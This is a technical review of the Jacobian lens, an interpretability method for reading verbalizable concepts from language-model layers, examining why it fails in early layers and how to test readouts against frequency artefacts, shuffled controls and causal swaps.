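Gurnee and colleagues give two possible explanations for why the J-lens produces no meaningful readouts in the first third of the model. One is that the lens is degenerate in these layers and misses content that the vectors hold. The other is that the early residual stream "genuinely carries no linearly accessible and causally relevant verbalizable content".

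The second explanation fails only if an early layer contains something nameable that a linear method can find and that affects what the model does. An early layer could therefore hold a great deal of information without contradicting the explanation. The information might concern grammar or formatting, which the model needs but doesn't need to put into words. It might be in a form that no single direction can pick out, or the model might never use it.

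The onset also means something different under each explanation. If the early layers are empty in this sense, the onset marks the depth at which the model has done enough processing to form concepts. If the lens is degenerate, concepts may form earlier, and the onset marks only the depth at which the average Jacobian approximates the remaining layers well enough. The earlier the average starts, the more layers it has to span. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) finds that the average Jacobian's error is largest in the early layers of Qwen3-8B and attributes the lens's failure there to this error.

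None of the measures above can distinguish between the explanations, because all of them depend on J_l. Replacing J_l at L20 with an arbitrary matrix that maps every vector into a few dimensions would make the scores look much like random numbers, so the excess kurtosis would be near zero. The top tokens would rarely match the model's next token. The directions would describe the vector no better than random ones, so the occupancy would also be near zero. This would happen whether or not the vector at L20 represented a spider.

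A perfectly good lens would give similar results if the early layers held nothing for it to read. Even the collapse into a few dimensions could come from either a flaw in the averaging or a real lack of early directions that consistently push the model towards particular words.

The agreement among the measures is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. They all summarize the same matrices, so if the matrices are bad before L38, all the measures will change there together. The CKA blocks have the same weakness. They show that the early layers' J-lens directions form their own group, but Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this fits either explanation.

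*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the J-lens is derived from the model's own response to small changes, not trained towards a decoding target, so its failures can carry information about the architecture. That makes them worth studying, but a failure at an early layer doesn't show that the layer is empty. The later layers may respond too differently from one context to the next for their average response to be useful.

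In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the J-lens ranked the model's own next token far worse than the logit lens did in the early layers of the smallest GPT-2. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence when fitting the lens improved its average early rank from 8,320 to 408. Both versions of the lens were applied to the same vectors, so much of the poor score must have come from the fitting. The new lens may not have read more from those vectors, though, because a lens can improve its ranks just by favouring common tokens, as the post warns. Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from leaving out the first several tokens in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

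Stronger evidence has to come from measurements that do not use the lens, and Gurnee and colleagues report two that also change near L38. When they gave the model a blend of two words as input, its internal state began to settle on one word or the other at about that depth. They also calculated, from the model's weights alone, that the output directions of MLP neurons connect to the attention weights more unevenly than random directions do just at the onset. Both results suggest that the model itself changes near L38, but neither rules out nameable concepts in earlier layers.

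## Why the average Jacobian fails far from the output

The J-lens may fail in the early layers because its average Jacobian is a poor substitute for the layers that follow. The matrix replaces every layer between the one being read and the output, which is only a few layers near the output but almost the whole model near the input. Two mathematical accounts, published in August and October 2026, explain why the substitution should get worse with distance, but they differ on what the matrix approximates.

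### From small changes to whole vectors

Yan and colleagues, who wrote the August account, start from the fact that a Jacobian is exact only for very small changes. Let h be the vector at some layer and position, and let f(h) be the average of the final-layer vectors at that position and all later ones. For a small change δ,

f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + J(h) δ

Where f is more curved, J(h) changes faster as h moves, so the approximation holds over a shorter distance. But the J-lens multiplies its matrix by the whole vector, which is not a small change, so the Jacobian's accuracy for small changes does not show that the lens will work.

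For whole vectors, the natural choice is linear regression. It finds the map Wh + b that predicts f(h) with the smallest average squared error over the vectors the model actually produces. The best matrix is

W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The first factor measures how the output varies with the input. The second corrects for some entries of h varying more than others, or varying together. This formula requires no derivatives and holds for any distribution of vectors with an invertible covariance matrix.

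Stein's lemma, a 1981 result in statistics, implies that the average Jacobian equals W* exactly if h follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction).

The proof uses integration by parts to move the derivative from f to the probability density p(h):

E[J(h)] = −E[f(h) g(h)ᵀ], where g(h) = ∇ log p(h)

This step works for any smooth density, as long as f does not grow too fast. The vector g(h) points towards regions where h is more likely to lie. For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, g(h) is −Σ⁻¹(h − μ), and substituting this into the equation gives the regression formula. So for a Gaussian, averaging the local slopes of f also gives the slope of the best linear fit to f.

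### Curvature and non-Gaussian vectors

Two errors separate the J-lens from a perfect prediction of f(h). The first comes from curvature. Even the best matrix leaves an average squared error of

E‖f(h) − E[f(h)] − W*(h − μ)‖²

and no other matrix can reduce it. Suppose that h is a single number, equally likely to be positive or negative by any given amount, and that f(h) = h². The slopes on the two sides cancel, and the best straight line is flat. A linear lens would find nothing, although h determines the output completely.

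The second error appears when the vectors are not Gaussian. If r(h) is the difference between g(h) and its Gaussian form, then

W* − E[J(h)] = E[(f(h) − E[f(h)]) r(h)ᵀ]

The error is zero for Gaussian vectors. It is also zero for any distribution if f is linear, because the local slope is the same everywhere. It can be large when f is curved and the vectors lie away from the places where f is steep.

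For example, suppose that h is always close to either 3 or −3, and that f is tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1 and −1. The function is almost flat near both values of h, so its average slope is about 0.01, while the regression slope is about 0.33. The average Jacobian therefore makes the signal about 34 times weaker than the regression does, even though the sign of h determines the output.

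Claude Sonnet 4.5 may contain switches of this kind. When Gurnee and colleagues gave it blends of two country names, its internal state in the early layers changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about L38, the state stayed near one country until the proportions reached a threshold, then jumped to the other. Near an unblended input, a small early push towards the other country should therefore barely change the state after L38, and the Jacobian would understate the difference between the two countries. This is an inference, because the experiment did not measure Jacobians.

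The same experiment shows that the J-lens can read some information before L38. When the input was unblended, the country names began to rank highly in its readouts a few layers into the model.

Yan and colleagues estimated both errors at each layer of Qwen3-8B. Both were smaller at layers closer to the output, and so was the total error, which they measured directly. We expect part of this trend in any transformer, because fewer layers remain to add curvature.

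The paper's formula for the total is harder to interpret because it adds the squared prediction error, a distance between vectors, to the squared size of W* − E[J(h)], a difference between matrices. The sum equals the true prediction error only if the entries of h are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. In general, the second term should be E‖(W* − E[J(h)])(h − μ)‖², which gives more weight to directions in which h varies more. The separate trends are therefore better evidence than the total.

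### Whether regression is the right target

Ostrow and colleagues, who wrote the October account, object that transformer vectors are far from Gaussian. Some entries take extreme values much more often than in a bell curve, and a few are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues' error formula still applies, because it covers non-Gaussian vectors, but nobody can assume the J-lens is close to the best linear map without first showing that the error is small.

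In the smallest GPT-2, extreme entries seem to influence the fitted matrix. *J-Lens*, a post about a failed replication, describes a test that kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the average Jacobian. These traced back to two of the model's three known outlier dimensions, which are residual-stream entries with unusually large values. The lens then returned only nine different top tokens across 60 test prompts, all filler such as commas and spaces. This is weak evidence about larger models, but it shows that the largest entries in the matrix need not be the most meaningful.

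Gurnee and colleagues had already used Stein's lemma to motivate another method, the template lens, which finds directions for words that span several tokens. They warned that the vectors are not Gaussian and that the output depends on more than the one vector being read.

The second warning matters even when everything is Gaussian. Suppose that the output is h + c, where c comes from an earlier position and averages h/2 for any given h. Increasing h by 1 while leaving c alone increases the output by 1, so the Jacobian is 1. The regression slope is 1.5, because when h is larger by 1 in the data, c is also larger by 0.5 on average.

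This can make the Jacobian preferable for reading intermediate concepts. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, gives the example of a model processing the concept of basketball. A regression predicts everything the final layer is likely to contain in such contexts, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian measures the effect of a push too small to trigger that processing, so it stays closer to what the vector contains now.

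If this is right, the gap between W* and the average Jacobian is not simply an error. A lens that used W* might skip ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, so removing the gap could improve predictions of the final layer without making intermediate concepts easier to read. Curvature is a problem for both matrices, and the review's author still calls the average Jacobian a crude tool and expects it to produce noisy directions, miss some concepts and give false positives.

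### The position pairs that dominate the average

Some pairs of positions count for much more than others in the J-lens's average. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly a change at position t affects the final layer at position t′ with a quantity they call the Jacobian energy:

E_l(t, t′) = ‖∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t‖²

In Qwen3-8B, a small share of the pairs held most of the energy. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or to a close neighbour, which mostly reflects next-token prediction. Others involved a few special positions that either influenced many later positions or were influenced by many earlier ones.

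Yan and colleagues reasoned that the remaining pairs mainly add noise, so they rebuilt the lens using only the highest-energy pairs. They fitted every version on the same 200 examples and tested it on six kinds of task. They scored each version by counting the layer-position combinations at which an intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens.

| Position pairs kept | Average of six tasks | Multi-step questions | Multilingual prompts |
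|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 16.58 | 40.07 |
| Top 50% | 18.60 | 15.58 | 38.53 |
| Top 20% | 22.14 | 16.35 | 48.40 |
| Top 10% | 22.00 | 15.78 | 47.38 |
| Top 1% | 16.45 | 13.26 | 31.56 |

Keeping the top 10% or 20% raised the average score by about 18%, but it did not help with multi-step questions, such as those where the model must identify a planet before naming its colour. Keeping only the top 1% did worse than keeping everything. The score adds up all the layers, so the 18% gain may have come entirely from layers where the lens already worked. Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

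They also found that total energy was highest in the early layers and fell towards the output. It was spread over more position pairs in the early layers than in the later ones.

Small changes to early vectors can therefore have large effects on the final layer, yet the J-lens works worst on these vectors. The comparison with later layers is not entirely fair, because early vectors are usually shorter, so a change of fixed size alters them proportionally more. Even so, weak effects alone probably do not explain the failure. The effects could also be strong but inconsistent, and so partly cancel in the average.

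### Strong effects that cancel

Ostrow and colleagues explain the J-lens with three factors: the response size a, the coherence across lags ρ_τ (a lag is the number of tokens between a push and its effect), and the coherence across contexts ρ_c. These factors describe this cancellation without assuming that the vectors are Gaussian.

Ostrow and colleagues find ρ_τ by averaging the effects at all lags within each context and dividing the typical length of these averages by a, the average length before any cancellation. The factor ρ_c is the fraction of that typical length left after they also average over contexts.

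The leading direction of the J-lens is the one the matrix stretches most, so it has the largest product of the three factors. Each later direction has the largest product among those perpendicular to the earlier ones.

As an illustration, imagine vectors with two entries and two equally common kinds of context. A push on the first entry always changes the output by +1. A push on the second changes it by +1 in half of the contexts and by −1 in the rest. The two Jacobians and their average are

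| | Effect of the first entry | Effect of the second entry |
|---|---|---|
| First kind of context | +1 | +1 |
| Second kind of context | +1 | −1 |
| Average | +1 | 0 |

If the vector is (1, 4), its second entry contributes 4 to the output in one kind of context and −4 in the other. The lens registers only the first entry, which contributes 1. For the second entry, a is 1 and ρ_c is 0, so the lens misses the stronger signal even though it affects the output in every context.

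In practice, the cancellation would be only approximate. With 1,000 contexts and random signs, the average effect of the second entry would typically be about 0.03 in either direction, which adds noise to the readout.

The more layers an effect passes through, the more often it can change direction. If each layer had an independent 2% chance of reversing an effect, the average effect across contexts after n layers would be 0.96ⁿ of its original size. This is about 0.66 after 10 layers and 0.09 after 60, even though the effect would still have its full strength in each context. Real layers are not this simple. Near the output, the Jacobian is close to the identity matrix, which is the same in every context and so does not cancel when averaged.

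Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on a toy problem where they knew what information the model needed. They trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables, each moving around a ring of eight states. With each token, one variable tended to stay still, one to make a quarter turn and one to make a half turn. Their theoretical coherences across lags were 1, 0.35 and 0.24.

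At the input of the first layer, the J-lens ranked the variables in this order in all eight training runs. Between the two layers, it did so in seven. The models predicted the sequences about as well as possible, so they were using all three variables, but the lens gave less weight to the ones that changed faster.

A different average could favour the faster variables. Ostrow and colleagues multiplied the effect at each lag by a rotating factor, so that effects turning at the matching speed no longer cancelled. They suggest that such lenses could help find information that changes from word to word, such as syntax, but so far they have tried them only on the toy problem.

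### How distance narrows the lens

Differences in response size can also hide a direction, even if its effects are perfectly consistent. If the effect of a push grows by a factor of e^χ in each layer, it grows by a factor of e^(Tχ) over T layers. The growth rate χ is a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly small disturbances grow in a dynamical system.

In this second illustration, two directions start with equal effects, but their growth rates differ by 0.05 per layer. After T layers, the stronger effect is e^(0.05T) times the weaker one.

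| Layers to the output | Ratio of the two effects | Weaker direction's share of the squared effects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 27% |
| 60 | 20 | 0.2% |

Both directions contribute substantially ten layers from the output. Sixty layers away, the matrix is almost one-dimensional, and a concept along the weaker direction would have to be 20 times as strong in the vector to contribute equally. The normalisation before the unembedding matrix cannot correct this imbalance, because it mostly rescales the whole vector. With thousands of directions, small differences in growth could leave only a few that contribute much. This would fit the finding that the early J-lens directions collapse into a small subspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

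Averaging does not always have this narrowing effect. Ostrow and colleagues construct a case in which every Jacobian strongly favours some directions, but the favoured directions differ at random between contexts. The average Jacobian then stretches all directions equally. For example, if one matrix multiplies two entries by 1 and 0.1, and another multiplies them by 0.1 and 1, the average multiplies both by 0.55. The collapse in Claude Sonnet 4.5 can therefore happen only if some directions have stronger or more consistent effects than the rest.

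The theory's predictions about depth are still untested in large models. Ostrow and colleagues fitted the lens on a single dataset and examined only the middle of each open model. In the 40-layer Qwen3-14B, the growth gap in the illustration would produce a ratio of about 2.7 from the middle of the model and 7.4 from the start. Measurements at several depths could show whether the ratio in real models grows this way, and whether coherence also falls with distance from the output.

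### Weak effects and inconsistent effects

These measurements would also help to decide what the early failure means. If a direction has a small response size, small pushes along it barely change the output in any context. That would support the view that the model makes little use of what the direction encodes, although the switch example shows that a small push can have almost no effect even when the value itself is decisive. If the response size is large and the coherence is low, the direction does affect the output, but averaging hides the effect. The J-lens matrix contains only the product of the three factors, so it can't distinguish these cases.

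Researchers could find a direction for a concept such as "spider" without using the J-lens, then measure the three factors for it at L20 and L50. High response size and low coherence at L20 would show that the J-lens can miss an influential direction at that layer. They would still need other evidence that the direction represents spiders there.

Both accounts lead us to expect poor early readouts even if the early layers contain nameable concepts. A failed readout at L20 is therefore weak evidence that "spider" is absent. But neither account shows that it is present. An early layer that held only the current token and some grammatical information would be just as far from the output, and its average Jacobian could have the same errors.

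A better lens could provide that evidence. *R-lens* modifies the J-lens's backward pass to limit the build-up of error across layers, and reports that the modified lens recovers some concepts from early layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that the modification can change which directions stand out, especially in early layers, but leaves the model's own vectors unchanged. Any concept that only the R-lens finds must therefore come from reading the same vector differently.

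## How to tell a real readout from an artefact

A vocabulary lens returns a ranked list of words for any vector, even one made of random numbers, so a sensible word near the top doesn't prove that the lens has read the layer. The word should rank high because of what the vector holds, and it should rank lower when the vector comes from an unrelated text. The model should also use what the word names, so that removing it changes the answer. The usual comparisons of lenses only partly check these conditions and are least reliable in the early layers.

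### Agreement with the next token

The easiest test is to compare a lens's readout with the model's own next-token prediction. Gurnee and colleagues did this for all three lenses in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens matched the model's predictions best at every depth, which is what it is trained to do. The J-lens matched them less well than even the logit lens through most of the network.

Gurnee and colleagues call this "a feature rather than a defect", since a lens scores better on the test if it skips ahead to the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in models, sums up the objection by calling the tuned lens's training objective correlational rather than causal.

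The test also rewards a lens for favouring common words, as the tuned lens's offset does in the early layers.

### The failed replication on GPT-2

The failed GPT-2 replication, from September 2026, relied on next-token agreement. The author ran 60 held-out prompts through GPT-2 small and recorded how highly each lens ranked the model's top prediction. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank for that token was in the thousands in the early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. In GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and better by one place at the other.

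The J-lens gave lower probabilities than the other lens to the tokens one to five places ahead, even though it averages over later positions and so might be expected to do better on tokens further ahead. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the gap was 8 to 9 nats at every distance, which is a factor of roughly 3,000 to 8,000. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from about 5 nats at one place ahead to about 7 at five.

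A coding error probably doesn't explain this, because the computed gradients matched direct measurements to within about one part in a million. The first lens was fitted on only 30 sequences, but refitting it on 150 changed little.

The replication is most useful for what it shows about token frequency. GPT-2's output step adds a fixed amount to each token's score, and both lenses inherit it. Across a sample of 300,000 tokens, this amount had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of a token's frequency. Subtracting it changed the median ranks at layer 0 dramatically:

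| Lens | Original rank | Rank without the fixed amount |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 43 | 910 |
| J-lens | 2,759 | 40,992 |

A random ranking of GPT-2's vocabulary would put the right token at about 25,000. The J-lens's original rank was much better than chance, but removing the fixed amount made it much worse than chance. Its apparent success at this layer therefore came from favouring common tokens. The logit lens's rank also worsened, but it stayed far better than chance and still beat the J-lens's rank at all 11 layers.

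Outlier dimensions produced a second false success. The version of the J-lens that kept only the largest 1% of its matrix entries returned only filler as its top tokens, and its output barely depended on the text. It still won this test at 7 of 11 layers, beating a lens that did respond to the text.

A separate engineering post, *Anthropic's J-Lens*, also found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on next-token agreement in GPT-2 medium. The strongest directions in the lens's matrix, J, were about ten times as strong as the direct path through the residual stream, and they gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Adding an adjustable multiple of the identity matrix to J (J + λI) improved agreement at every layer. At layer 12, the adjusted lens scored 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens.

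Much of this improvement is automatic, because a larger λ brings the adjusted lens closer to the logit lens, which already performed better. Only the adjusted lens's small lead at layer 12 can't be explained this way, and some of the post's comparisons used just 32 samples.

These results are weak evidence about larger models. The GPT-2 models have at most 355 million parameters, and the logit lens works unusually well on them. The replication also didn't test the J-lens on intermediate concepts, which it is mainly meant to read.

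The small number of fitting sequences is probably a lesser problem, because the J-lens needed few prompts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But early layers need more data. In *Anthropic's J-Lens*, the fitting error at layer 4 was about four times that at layer 20, and it shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of prompts, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many prompts to be as accurate as layer 20.

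### Recovering a known intermediate concept

To test the J-lens on its intended use, Gurnee and colleagues put together six sets of prompts whose intermediate concepts they already knew. The sets cover multi-step questions, other languages, arithmetic, rhyming couplets, misspelled words and passages that evoke an unnamed idea. *R-lens* uses similar prompts, such as one that evokes "fame" by describing a person whom strangers photograph in shops.

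The measure is pass@k, the share of concepts that appear among the lens's top k tokens at any layer:

pass@k = (1/N) Σ 1[min_l rank_l(c_i) ≤ k]

Here c_i is the concept for prompt i, and the bracket equals 1 if the concept's best rank across the layers is k or better. Gurnee and colleagues combined the results for many values of k into one score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the concept first.

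The J-lens outperformed the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and evoked ideas but large on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing from the couplets or the evoked ideas, where the next token is a line break or a full stop.

However, pass@k reveals very little about early layers, because it keeps only the best layer for each concept. A lens that ranks "Mars" first from L20 to L80 gets the same score as one that does so only at L80. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that intermediate concepts probably remain in the vector until late layers, where the logit lens works well. The test can therefore hide the J-lens's advantage at earlier depths.

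Taking the best layer also gives a lens more chances to succeed by luck. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random ranking has a 2% chance of putting a given concept in the top 1,000. Over 24 independent random rankings, the chance of at least one success is about 38%. This can make all lenses look better than they are, though it doesn't favour any particular one.

*The Jacobian lens*, an interactive web page, shows how much the best-layer score can hide. It fitted a J-lens to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a 24-layer model, and tested it on the same six sets. The J-lens scored higher on all six, with 0.530 against 0.262 on multi-step questions but only 0.039 against 0.031 on couplets.

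They then counted how often the J-lens ranked the concept higher than the logit lens did at each layer. The share was only 15.8% in the early layers, began to rise around layer 6 or 7, and peaked at 59.5% at layer 17. The early layers therefore contributed little to the J-lens's clean sweep, and the page describes the first third of the model as noisy for both lenses.

### Changing the vector

Causal tests check whether the model uses the direction that a lens gives for a concept. Ablation removes the part of the vector that lies along it. For a direction v of length 1, the new vector is

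h − (v · h)v

Gurnee and colleagues ablated the intermediate concept's direction and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. On multi-step questions, ablating the J-lens direction had roughly twice the effect of ablating the logit lens or tuned lens direction.

A larger effect doesn't prove that the direction represents the right concept. In the middle layers, the next MLP block amplifies J-lens directions far more than random ones, so ablating the direction of an unrelated word might also do considerable damage. Ablating unrelated J-lens directions of similar strength would help rule this out.

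Swapping is more specific because it should produce a particular new answer. If a vector extends 5 units along "Mars" and 1 unit along "Venus", a swap exchanges the two amounts, and the model should then give the colour of Venus instead of Mars. J-lens swaps changed the model's first choice to the predicted answer substantially more often than swaps with the other lenses, at all three model sizes tested. When J-lens swaps failed, the original concept's direction had usually been weak before the swap.

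A swap can also succeed for the wrong reason. The directions for "France" and "Paris" may be so similar that strengthening "France" directly strengthens "Paris", without the model working out the capital. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tested for this in Qwen3.6-27B by also swapping the answers themselves. On multi-step questions, swapping the answers always worked better than swapping the intermediate concepts. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. But in the middle layers of Claude, Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept worked better than swapping the answer, as expected if the model computes the answer from that concept.

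*JLence*, a reproduction on four Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models, shows why an edit's effect on unrelated questions matters too. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about France's capital, language, continent and currency. In Qwen2.5-7B, the edit did not affect the answer about Germany's capital, and "Beijing" had a probability of about 0.5%. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the same edit gave "Beijing" a probability of 72% as Germany's capital, so it seems to have replaced European countries in general.

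The same project found that ablating the 40 strongest J-lens directions in that Gemma model cut its score on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, while ablating 40 random ones cut it by 31.8%. Without the random control, the first figure would have looked like good evidence that the model reasons with J-lens directions. *JLence* attributes the failure partly to the size of the models.

Random directions can be too weak a control. Ostrow and colleagues also compared the J-lens with principal components, the directions along which a model's vectors vary most. These had much larger effects than random directions, and in Qwen3-14B they matched the J-lens in strength after the fifth direction. A test of a J-lens direction should therefore also include other high-variance directions as controls.

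### What the open models show about early layers

Nanda and colleagues fitted their J-lens on 25 prompts. It worked on misspelled words and other languages. Nanda also counts evoked ideas as a success, despite poor scores, because related words ranked highly. It failed on couplets and arithmetic, possibly because of experimental error or the weaker model. The similarities between layers formed four or five overlapping bands, less distinct than the three in Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is another reason not to expect every model to have one clear onset layer.

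In *JLence*, both lenses rarely matched the next token in the early layers. In the middle layers, the result depended on the model. The logit lens did as well as the J-lens or better in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B the J-lens matched the model's first choice 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. The J-lens's poor next-token performance in GPT-2 therefore does not hold for every model.

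One of the project's examples seems to show the J-lens working before L38. The prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the J-lens ranked "France" first at layer 6 of 28 (about L21) and "Paris" near the top from layer 7. The logit lens did not rank "Paris" highly until about layer 22.

This is suggestive, but the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so the model could associate it with both words without working out the country and then its capital. The middle-layer readouts also included "Rome" and "Venice", which suggests a general association with European places. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, "Paris" didn't reach first place until layer 25 of 42, or about L60.

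*An Exploration of the J-lens* questions whether the early layers form a distinct block. It examines Gemma-4-31B, whose final normalisation shrinks some entries about 30 times more than others. Leaving out this rescaling badly distorted the map of similarities between layers, and removing eight entries largely restored it.

Even with the rescaling, the strongest early directions mostly gave tiny pushes to a huge number of tokens, many of which never occurred in the author's text sample. The author concludes that Gemma's early layers look alike only because the usual measure counts these pushes as important, and suspects the same is true of Claude. The analysis is unfinished, but if it is right, the early block is weak evidence of a distinct stage of processing. Even then, the analysis would not show that the early layers contain nameable concepts.

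### Tests for an early-layer claim

Suppose a researcher claims that a new lens can read "spider" at L20 in the prompt about the animal that spins webs. The claim would be much more convincing if the lens passed four tests.

**Per-layer scores.** The researcher should report how often the lens recovers the concept at L20, using questions the model answers correctly. An average over the whole model, or the score from the best layer for each prompt, could hide a complete failure at L20. *R-lens* reports pass@10 for each layer and limits its multi-step and multilingual questions to those the model answers correctly.

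As a **frequency control**, the researcher can subtract from each token's score the average score that the lens gives that token at L20 over ordinary text. This removes any fixed preference, whether for common words or for words that a faulty matrix favours. It also helps to count how many different tokens appear among the top ones. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that their template lens often returned the same few irrelevant words, which they then filtered out.

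A shuffled control scores each readout against the concept from a different prompt. If the right animal appears in the top ten for 30% of prompts and an animal from another prompt appears for 28%, the lens has detected little more than the general topic. A better check uses prompts that share words but require different concepts, such as "the animal that spins webs" and "the animal that gets caught in webs". A real readout should rank "fly" above "spider" for the second prompt, while a lens that only detects associations with "webs" may return "spider" for both.

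A real readout should pass a **causal test**. Swapping "spider" for "ant" at L20 should change the answer from "eight" to "six", and should work better than swapping "eight" for "six" directly. The swap should not change answers to unrelated questions, and equally large changes along random or high-variance directions should have less effect. The researcher must also restrict the change to early layers. *R-lens* includes an ablation limited to the first half of each model, but in a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5 this would still include layers after the onset at L38.

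A negative result in the causal test is harder to interpret, because the answer could stay the same even if the lens had read the vector correctly. If the researcher removes "spider" from one position at L20, later layers can still use attention to retrieve "spins" and "webs" from earlier positions and recompute "spider".

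## What early layers contain

In the spider prompt, early layers still hold the words "spins" and "webs". These are only ingredients of the concept, and a lens that returned them at L20 would show nothing that a reader couldn't already see in the prompt. If early layers mostly hold such ingredients, even a perfect lens would reveal little beyond the prompt.

### Present, accessible and reportable

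Saying that a layer contains a concept can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that some procedure, however complicated, could work out the concept from the layer's vectors. A stronger claim is that the concept is linearly accessible, meaning that a linear probe (a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a vector's entries) could detect it. The strongest claim is that the model uses the concept in a form that would let it name the concept when prompted.

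Information can be present without being linearly accessible. Suppose that a vector has two entries, each 1 or −1, and that a concept applies when they are equal. The product of the entries is 1 exactly when the concept applies, but no weighted sum can separate (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so a linear probe fails. An MLP block could compute the product and store it in a new entry, which would make the concept linearly accessible without adding any information.

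A model can also use information it can't report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose lines all broke at about the same width. Claude continued the passage and broke its own line in roughly the right place, so it must have kept track of the length. Yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens readouts, and swapping the J-lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break.

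When asked for the line's length instead, Claude answered "46", and numbers appeared in the readouts at twenty positions. The same swap now changed the answer to "65". The lens could therefore read line lengths, but only when Claude needed them for an answer.

Verb tense gave a similar result. A past-tense sentence shifted the output of a linear probe for tense by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Gurnee and colleagues took these measurements in the layers where the lens works, so a broken lens can't explain the word's low rank. Early layers could hold a great deal of this kind of information, which a vocabulary lens would miss even though a probe could detect it.

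### The input survives

Early layers preserve the text in the weak sense that a layer's vectors, taken together, almost always identify the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same final-layer vector at the last position. The model computes that vector from the vectors at any earlier layer, so two prompts with identical vectors at every position of an earlier layer would also have identical final vectors.

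The proof covers transformers that predict text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary, a maximum text length and at least one attention head in every layer. Every component must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that rules out functions with a kink. Training must start from weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then run for a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) confirms that GPT-2 meets these conditions.

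The proof takes any two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so small that a random choice has zero probability of landing in it. A single choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case, and one can be built with an attention head that attends only to the first token where the prompts differ. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that training cannot move the weights into that set.

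Someone could still build a model that breaks the rule, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector. The proof also doesn't cover models whose weights are rounded to save memory. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared 100,000 prompts in about 5 billion pairs, and found no match at any layer. They also found none after rounding the weights of several models.

The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. Part of this increase may occur because vectors are longer in later layers.

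They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "a b". SIPIT runs the model on each candidate for the first token and keeps the one whose vector matches the observed vector. With "a" in place, it does the same for the second token. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the internal states of GPT-2 small. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with about 65 minutes for trying candidates at random. The algorithm needs the vectors at every position of a layer. In principle, the last vector alone is enough, but proving that only requires comparing prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that vector to future work.

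The SIPIT paper concludes that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is true only in the sense that the printed prompt also contains the information, since anyone who knows about animals can work out the answer "spider" from it. SIPIT recovers the words "spins webs" but doesn't identify the animal. When a lens misses "spider" in an early layer, the model still has the input, but it either hasn't yet worked out the animal or holds the result in a form that the lens can't read.

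### From word pieces to words

Some of the early computation only prepares the text. Word pieces such as the "ook" in "crookedly" have no useful meaning alone. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) credits a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with the idea that early layers assemble these pieces, a process they called detokenization. Detokenization also covers names of several words. For example, researchers reported in 2023 that early layers build a single representation of the company "Beats Music".

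In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) located where models assemble words by using activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another to see what changes. Llama2-7B assembles English words in two stages at layer 1. They found the same two stages in twelve models, but the depth depended on how the model encodes token positions. Models with rotary encodings, now the usual choice, took 1 to 5 layers, while models with learned absolute encodings, such as GPT-2, took 5 to 10.

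The first five layers of a 32-layer model reach only about L16. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 assembles words as quickly, word assembly could explain the poor readouts in its first few layers but not those just before L38.

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) argues that models match a word's assembled pieces against an inner lexicon, a store of words separate from the token vocabulary. The lexicon is "soft" because the model combines several vectors to represent a word and may retrieve the same word at more than one layer. To look for such words, the researchers passed multi-token words through a model and tested whether they could recover all the pieces from a single internal vector.

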